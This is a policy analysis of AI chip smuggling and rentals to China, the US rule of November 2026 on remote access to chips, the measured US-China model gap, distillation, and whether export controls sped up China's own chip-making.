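A list of every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 of chips that went missing or went to China totals about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. The second involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's servers, it found the equivalent of only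 about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. Prosecutors have not proved most of these allegations in court, and in the Supermicro indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025.

Epoch estimated total smuggling from known cases by guessing how much of it outsiders notice. It assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is weak support for a detection rate. After discounts for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, this gave a median of 530,000 H100e. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000. The two estimates overlap a good deal, which is somewhat reassuring, but both use rough guesses about what reporters miss.

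Other counts are broadly compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, while Epoch's figure for that year is about 169,000. CNAS also reports that Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Epoch's analysis of trade records covers another part of the traffic. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the Supermicro case's value per chip, the gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may have held no restricted chips, and some may belong to cases Epoch had already counted.

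Chinese purchasing records show very little of the restricted compute that reaches China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Epoch estimates that restricted chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s reached China in 2025.

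That was three times the 2024 amount, so smuggling grew at least as fast as legal sales worldwide. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. Epoch points out that American rules formally loosened and that investigators broke up several large operations, either of which could have reduced smuggling.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company needed an American licence to own restricted chips abroad, but apparently not to rent them. BIS confirmed the ownership rule in guidance of 31 May, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

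National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand entered the world's top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

The Institute for Progress, as relayed by ServerNews, estimated China's rented compute at about 1 million H100e in 2026, a little over a fifth of its total, and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from late November 2026, calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel" but independently arrives at about a fifth. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third. The rented quantity seems to have grown since then, while the rest of China's compute grew faster. Rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they matter more for the biggest models. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide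 about 1.2 million H100e, or a third, of the compute China can use to train these models.

By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the foreign capacity that Epoch associates with Chinese tenants. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres of their own in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled what China rents. BIS returned the applications without a decision. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

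When Chinese companies rent chips, the US compute lead shrinks, but their progress isn't necessarily easier to hide. The owner of a data centre knows who its large customers are, can usually tell how much they use, and can cut them off. The Carnegie Endowment lists this among the arguments for leaving cloud access alone, because it lets Washington see some of what Chinese companies are doing and gives it leverage for later. Washington gets no such information or leverage when chips are smuggled.

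### Chips made abroad for Chinese designers

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. Washington had tried to stop this for advanced AI processors, mainly by making factories presume that any advanced chip was restricted unless the evidence showed otherwise. According to ChinaTalk, factories and chip-packaging firms could still clear Chinese designs themselves, without a licence, by certifying that the chips fell outside the limits.

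Nobody has a good estimate of how many AI chips got through this way, and ChinaTalk leaves them out of its model. The largest known case, Huawei's purchase of more than two million TSMC dies through shell companies, relied on deception rather than certification. With two dies in each 910C, those dies would make about 760,000 H100e if Huawei had enough memory to finish the chips. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But estimates of China's stock already include Huawei's finished chips, so adding the dies would double-count them.

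Under the November rule, chip designers from most countries outside Taiwan and a group of close allies can no longer self-certify advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This applies to Israeli designers as well as Chinese ones. The Financial Times, cited by ChinaTalk, reported that TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Some of these chips, especially those for phones, have little to do with training AI, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most of them eventually.

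### The rule of 16 November 2026

Officials had long been working on a remote-access rule when the Megaspeed scandal made it urgent. By November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments had confirmed a criminal investigation of the company, which had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. On 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid the scandal, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was nearly ready and could help Commerce answer its critics. Commerce's announcement of the rule said it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for Commerce to describe its own regulation. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quoted a post by Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White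 House, saying that the Huang controversy had driven the rule.

Press reports differ on the date. BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November, a Sunday. The rule went on public display on the 16th and took effect on the 19th, when the Federal Register published it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. As an "interim final" rule, it binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments.

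BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre outside China that it knows will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. That equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s, which is why ChinaTalk puts the limit at 760 chips and VOA puts it at some 330 of Nvidia's more advanced ones. Both figures are far below the hundreds of thousands of chips in the Johor sites.

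The rule puts several duties on suppliers and data centres:

- A supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the matter before shipping.
- A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it receives the chips needs a licence from that point.
- Data centres that already did so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.
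- Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptably high. Buyers with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates to the list of destinations. That requirement apparently comes from the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. The repeal restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries.

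BIS will decide applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh. It also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers or video viewers see next. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS accepts that most of the chips there only rank videos, the rule will not cover a large part of what it was meant to restrict. The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to change that.

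Some lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to restrict chip rentals. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS went ahead with the rule without it. BIS argues that renting was covered all along, since its 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review finds this hard to reconcile with how BIS had enforced the 2023 rule, and a provider who relied on the earlier advice would have a fair complaint.

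ChinaTalk modeled how much the rule could delay China's large clusters in reaching a given amount of compute. By the end of 2028, each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China by a little over a month. The six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title would therefore require stopping more than half of rented compute. The model covers only compute, and ChinaTalk expects a narrower gap between the two countries' AI models. As of early December, the only enforcement by which to judge the rule was Commerce's decision to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

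### The lead after the leaks

A rough calculation from these estimates shows how much of the lead the leaks remove. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 15 million H100e. China owned about 1.1 million, smuggled chips added 660,000, and ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million includes rented ones. (ChinaTalk published its total four months later, by which time the American stock was larger too, so the third row of the table is a little harsh.)

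Epoch's growth rates and the 78 percent American share suggest roughly 30 million H100e of new American compute in 2026. At a ratio of 21 to 1, China's legal and domestic additions would be about 1.4 million. The fifth row adds the 700,000 H100e at Johor and Batam and smuggled compute, assuming smuggling continued at its 2025 rate.

| What the ratio covers | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
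|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2025, owned chips only | 14 |
| The same, with smuggled chips | 9 (range 6 to 11) |
| The same, with smuggled and rented chips | 6 |
| Additions in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 21 (8-bit) to 49 (4-bit) |
| Additions in 2026, with rented and smuggled chips | about 12 (8-bit) |
| Additions in 2026, unrestricted H200 sales (did not happen) | 6.7 to 1.2 |

Leaks cut the US lead in compute stock by more than half and its lead in new compute by a little under half. The remaining lead is still large, and several times what it would have been in the worst case with unrestricted H200 sales.

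For an inspector, the time it took to find the leaks matters as much as their size. Juniewicz published the Malaysian trade gap in September 2026, 9 to 32 months after the shipments it covers. If a covert project had held all 660,000 smuggled H100e at the end of 2025, it would have had compute equal to about 4 percent of the American total. By the earlier formula, it would use up a six-month margin in 29 months if progress responds strongly to compute (*a* = 0.5) and in 15 months if it responds weakly (*a* = 0.3). With the upper estimate of 1.6 million, the times are 18 and 12 months, so a discovery 32 months late would come after the margin was gone in all four cases.

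Growth in the leader's compute limits how much a covert project can gain. If American compute keeps growing 3.3 times a year and the covert project gets no new chips, the project would never gain more than about four months at *a* = 0.5, and would take about 20 months to gain six months at *a* = 0.3. But smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the assumption of no new chips is optimistic. An agreement that froze both sides' compute would also remove this advantage, because 660,000 hidden chips would not shrink relative to American compute for as long as the agreement lasted.

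Smuggled chips are spread among many companies, most of which are building ordinary products. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so the published dates probably overstate how long it took to detect the smuggling, though only the investigators know by how much.

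## Whether a lead in compute becomes a lead in capability

At the end of 2025 the United States had about six times China's compute, even counting the chips China had smuggled or rented. But hidden Chinese progress uses up the US lead in capability, which is measured in months. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian of the policy institute GovAI, quotes Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead". In early 2025 he had talked of a two-year lead, but most measurements since then put it between four and eight months.

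### The measured gap

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed to the list before seeing results. It combined the scores with a method from school testing that gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4's closest American match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

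Some people cite this evaluation as evidence that the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that Chinese models were losing ground, but also noted that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. CAISI reported the eight-month lag without claiming a trend. Its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag of six months. That Chinese model, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

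Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was largest just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, in May 2024. In December 2025 the gap was about 8 months, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

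| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | best Chinese and best American models, many fields | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four fields | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | best open-weight and best closed models, many fields | 4 months on average since January |

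An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the last row of the table is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the countries.

Two estimates that circulated as measures of the overall AI gap cover only cybersecurity. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

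### Why public tests can mislead

In October 2026, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between DeepSeek and its US rivals at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores on the public benchmark LiveBench, 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model.

Percentages like these shrink as both models approach the top of a test. CAISI's results show how much the choice of test matters:

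| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (public) | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Fixing faults in well-known software (public) | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Hacking challenges (public) | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 78% | 44% | 42% |

Developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and they choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI built the programming test in the last row and kept it private, so nobody could have trained on it. But the hacking challenges are public, and the gap there is just as wide. So memorised answers can't fully explain the smaller gap on DeepSeek's benchmarks, and some public tests are probably too easy to separate good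 models from very good ones.

Impressions of Kimi K3, which Beijing's Moonshot AI released in July 2026, changed quickly. It placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' preferences, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology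 gap with US* (2026).

Tests can also exaggerate the gap. For the GLM-5.2 and K3 comparisons, CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, so it measured abilities that ordinary customers can't use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all historical models with one fixed set of benchmarks, since every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

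If the concern is cheating, the bigger limitation is that these tests cover only released models. A covert project would release nothing, and American companies also have unreleased models, so the measured gap leaves out both.

### What the compute lead should have produced

The formula used earlier assumes that a side's speed is proportional to its compute raised to the power *a*. If the formula applied to China as a whole, a sixfold American lead in compute would slow Chinese developers to 41 percent of the American pace if *a* = 0.5, and 58 percent if *a* = 0.3. A gap of seven months at the start of 2024 would then have grown to 17 to 21 months by the end of 2025, but the actual gap was about eight months.

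Part of the difference is that the American lead was smaller in 2024 than at the end of 2025. American companies also spend a lot of compute on serving customers. Compute may also matter less than the formula assumes, and Epoch's estimates give that view some support. Alibaba's best open model of July 2025 took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and Grok 4, which xAI released the same month, took perhaps a hundred times as many. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on Epoch's index, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5 came out a month later and beat Grok 4, apparently with about an eighth of the training compute. The compute figures for the two American models are speculative, and none of these estimates include the experiments before the final training run, which may use more compute than the run itself.

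A more likely explanation is that following takes less compute than leading. A Chinese developer can read what others have published, copy a rival's model in part, or know that a method works before trying it. If *a* is between 0.3 and 0.5, Chinese companies would have got roughly 40 to 60 percent of their progress this way.

If both countries agreed to stop at a certain level, a covert project that went past it would have nobody ahead to learn from and would have to rely on its own compute. The formula may therefore describe that project fairly well, even though it fails to predict the gap between the two countries' public models.

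### DeepSeek as the test case

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that the final training run used 2,048 of Nvidia's reduced-performance H800 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of the whole project. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, only four months after OpenAI had previewed o1. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

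Amodei disagreed in an essay published that week. He wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was about what one would expect, because the cost of reaching a given level was already falling by roughly a factor of four a year. He argued that R1 used a new training method that still gave large gains for little money, so several companies could produce a good reasoning model at once. He expected that to be temporary and thought the next stages would take millions of chips. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted tighter controls, but Epoch's figures fit his account of cost. Two years after GPT-4, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 scored 11 points higher with about a sixth of the training compute.

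In July 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese business publication that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign developers to get the same result, because their own methods and data were less efficient. In the technical report for V3.2, which it released in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to a smaller amount of training compute.

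DeepSeek's later models did not repeat R1's success. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. On Epoch's index, V3.2 scored about as high as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had in March 2025, roughly nine months earlier. By CAISI's measure V4 was eight months behind, but it was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A model that is cheaper to run lets a company with few chips serve more people or run more experiments.

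DeepSeek came close to the frontier when a new method was cheap to copy, then fell back to about the average lag for Chinese models. This is roughly what Amodei predicted. But DeepSeek is only one company, and it may have fallen back for reasons that have little to do with chips.

### Progress that needs few chips

The most ordinary ways for a rival to gain without much compute are published methods and the movement of researchers. Prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

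Downloading a rival's released model is even cheaper, but the models American companies release add little to what China already has. When OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it scored about 140 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's open model already scored 145, so a covert Chinese project would do better to start from a Chinese model.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can copy closed models. It avoids most of the trial and error, particularly if the answers include the reasoning that led to them. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, to turn smaller open models into good reasoners. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere got strong results in competition mathematics from only 1,000 examples of a Google model's reasoning, with 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s. They started with a capable Alibaba model, so the examples mostly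 brought out abilities it nearly had already.

Distillation also matters more than it used to, because companies do more of their work in post-training, the stage it can copy. Post-training refines a model after it has learned from general text. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this stage will take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5 percent in early 2024.

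In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that the distillation strengthened the case for chip controls, since a company needs chips to make use of what it extracts.

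On 8 September, according to The Korea Times, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. There is much less independent evidence, because only the companies that run the models can see the accounts. Those companies sell competing products, and the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them. Several Chinese companies deny the charge. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so poorly at hacking, because a copied model can be good at whatever its developer asked the original about and weak elsewhere. CAISI's mixed results fit this explanation, but ordinary tuning for popular benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

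A better test may be under way. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, reports that American companies have strengthened their defences and now hide more of their models' reasoning, and that DeepSeek is struggling with this. It estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. At the time, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 65 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell whether the defences or the chip controls caused it, because Washington restricted chip rentals in the same month. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, which is about the most direct sign so far that compute limits a leading Chinese developer.

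China would gain the most from stealing a finished model's weights. It is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model, but it has benefited from attempts at smaller thefts. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while he planned a business in China. Researchers at RAND warned in 2024 that AI companies were far from able to protect their weights from the most capable state hackers.

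Inspectors who count chips would see none of this. If *g* is the number of months of progress that a covert project copies or steals, the time inspectors have becomes

*T* = (*m* − *g*) × (*k*/*d*)^*a*

In the earlier example, with a six-month margin, a tenfold lead and *a* = 0.5, inspectors had 60 months. If the project steals four months of progress, they have 20 months, and if it steals six, they have none, however large the compute lead is.

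The size of *g* depends on how strong the models are that could be distilled or stolen. If an agreement capped both sides at the same level, distilling the other side's permitted models would not take a project far past the cap. But if an American company kept a stronger model for its own research, that model would be worth stealing. Security at the leading companies may therefore protect the margin as much as export controls do.

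### When progress speeds up progress

The formula also assumes that the covert project works at a constant speed. If AI systems help with AI research, each gain speeds up the next, and a small hidden lead could grow. In the example that gave inspectors 60 months, they would have 43 months if research speed doubled with every six months of progress, and 32 if it doubled with every three.

The larger danger comes after inspectors have caught a rival *g* months past an agreed ceiling and both sides race with all their chips. The rival has less compute, which multiplies its speed by 1/*k*^*a*, but it has better AI tools, which multiply its speed by 2^(*g*/*b*). If the second effect is larger, the rival starts out both ahead and faster, and the leader never catches up. The leader can therefore only afford to miss a covert gain smaller than

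*g* = *b* × *a* × log₂(*k*)

| Compute lead (*k*) | Progress that doubles research speed (*b*) | Largest tolerable gain at *a* = 0.5 | At *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 3 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 4 months | 2 months |

If the rival's head start is below this limit, compounding helps the leader in compute catch up. With a tenfold compute lead, *a* = 0.5 and a rival six months ahead, the leader would draw level in about six months if *b* = 6, compared with nine without compounding. Above the limit, the compute lead is no longer enough to catch up. Increasing that lead from sixfold to tenfold raises the limit only a little, because the limit grows with the logarithm of *k*, while a fall in *b* reduces it in proportion.

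Nobody knows *b*, and it may not be constant. In the best-known experiment on whether AI tools speed up skilled programmers, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and allowed AI on a random selection of the tasks. With the tools of early 2025, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. METR repeated the study and reported in February 2026 that the original developers now seemed to take about 18 percent less time with AI, though the uncertainty range included no effect. METR thought this result probably understated the benefit, because many developers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. Neither study looked at AI research itself, where waiting for experiments to finish can take longer than writing code.

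The measured gap is weak evidence against strong compounding so far. If AI had already greatly accelerated the leaders' research, their lead should have grown, but Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of only four months in 2026, compared with an average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. However, Chinese engineers also use AI tools, including American ones, so everyone may have sped up together.

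Researchers also disagree about whether compounding would make compute more or less important. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with ten times the chips could run ten times as many of them, which would raise *a*. A covert project would then be short of researchers as well as experiments. But much of the gain could come as better algorithms, which let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. A project that found such an algorithm first would in effect have more chips, and inspectors could not detect the increase by counting chips.

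### Dangerous uses that need little compute

Some of the military uses that BIS gave as reasons for the controls need very little compute by current standards. The Cray supercomputers on which American laboratories designed nuclear warheads in the 1980s did at most a few billion operations a second, while an H100 does about 34 trillion in 64-bit arithmetic. Russia and Ukraine have both used software that steers a drone onto its target in the last seconds of flight, and this software runs on a small board inside the drone.

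Cyberattacks are a newer example. In an evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 completed an entire simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The evaluators limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost at most $350 at DeepSeek V4's list prices. The simulated network had no defenders and was built to be breakable, so a real attack would be harder, but the cost of computing would hardly be the obstacle.

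For uses like these, a rival needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and being eight months behind the frontier only delays it by eight months. An agreement to prevent such uses would need inspectors to find particular programmes, some small enough to run on a few dozen chips.

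## Whether the controls sped up China's own chip-making

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, and China increasingly has to get them from its own factories. Critics of the export controls think Washington caused this, but they often treat two claims as one. The first is that the controls made Chinese officials and companies want domestic chips more and spend more on them. The second is that China now makes more AI chips than it would have without the controls. The first could be true and the second false, because Washington restricted both advanced chips and the goods needed to make them. Its ban on Nvidia's best chips gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, but its ban on the machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needed to make Huawei's chips made those orders harder to fill.

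### Chinese chip policy before October 2022

The national chip fund started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and Beijing added a second fund of about 204 billion yuan (roughly $29 billion) in 2019. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, called for China to supply 40 percent of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Chips fell far short of the 2020 target. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 17 percent of the chips the country used in 2021, up from 13 percent ten years earlier. Chinese-owned companies made less than 7 percent, and foreign companies' plants in China made the rest of the 17 percent.

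Some of the spending had also gone badly. HSMC, a much-publicised chip factory project in Wuhan, collapsed before it made any advanced chips, and in July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating the head of the chip fund.

China was further along in AI chips than these figures suggest, but it relied on Taiwan to make them. In 2019 Huawei released the Ascend 910, which TSMC made at 7 nanometres, and in 2020 American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. SMIC ordered one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines in 2018 and never received it, but it made 7-nanometre chips anyway. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found one of these chips in a bitcoin-mining machine. Bitcoin-mining chips are small and simple, so SMIC was still a long way from making good AI processors in quantity. But the process that Huawei's later chips depend on existed before the October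 2022 rule, so that rule can't have caused it.

### More money, and orders that moved to Huawei

In May 2024 Beijing set up a new chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as its 2014 and 2019 funds combined. The timing is weak evidence that the controls prompted the fund, because Beijing had started one every five years. Its size is slightly better evidence. The 2019 fund was 47 percent larger than the 2014 one, and another increase of 47 percent would have given about 300 billion yuan, roughly 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) less than the actual fund. But two funds are barely enough to establish a trend, and the 2019 fund may already have reflected US pressure, since it came after Washington had acted against ZTE and Huawei.

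Companies' spending on factories rose faster. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, counted about $28 billion of equipment sales in China in 2022 and almost $50 billion in 2024. Much of this money went to foreign suppliers. ASML's revenue from China rose from roughly €3 billion to €10 billion over the same two years, as Chinese chipmakers bought what they could before further restrictions. But growth in Huawei's research spending slowed, from about 13 percent a year between 2016 and 2021 to about 8 percent a year over the next three years.

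Purchasing rules changed too, though officials had started changing them before the American rule. In September 2022 the agency that supervises state-owned companies told them to replace foreign software by 2027. In late 2025, according to Reuters, officials told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and told chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Together with Beijing's guidance against buying Nvidia's chips, these rules reserved a large market for domestic makers.

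Orders then went to Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and quoted Jensen Huang saying that Nvidia had "dropped to zero" in China. That was no longer true by autumn, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in a quarter. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, claimed that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei's forecast works out at $3 billion a quarter, so his claim is plausible if smuggled chips are left out. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's production lines. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, described the two companies as set to dominate the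 Chinese market for AI servers.

In 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that China would meet 82 percent of its own demand for AI processors by 2027, up from 34 percent in 2024, while Bernstein forecast 55 percent for 2027. Neither forecast is a good measure of how much China makes, because China's share also rises when foreign sales fall. If Chinese firms sell 20 chips and foreign firms sell 80, and Washington or Beijing then cuts foreign sales to 20, the Chinese share rises from 20 to 50 percent with no increase in Chinese production. Finding out whether the controls sped up production requires looking at the factories.

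### Lithography

ASML's immersion machines print patterns by shining deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water onto a silicon wafer. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and print finer patterns in one pass. A factory without EUV can partly make up for it by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, but this takes longer and makes defects more likely. China has no EUV machines from ASML, and the Dutch government now restricts exports of the better DUV machines too.

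In July 2026 the Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna started mass production of immersion DUV machines, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's comparable output at 130 a year. The Chinese machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Reuters reported a Chinese EUV prototype in December 2025, but The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* describes it as years from production.

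Aishengna is some of the best evidence that the controls made China more determined to build its own lithography machines. Two state-owned Shanghai investors founded it with 7 billion yuan in August 2023, ten months after the American rule and shortly after the Dutch government announced its own restrictions on DUV machines. It then took in engineers from existing lithography companies, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which had been trying to build such machines for two decades. The controls therefore seem to have concentrated an existing effort and brought it more money.

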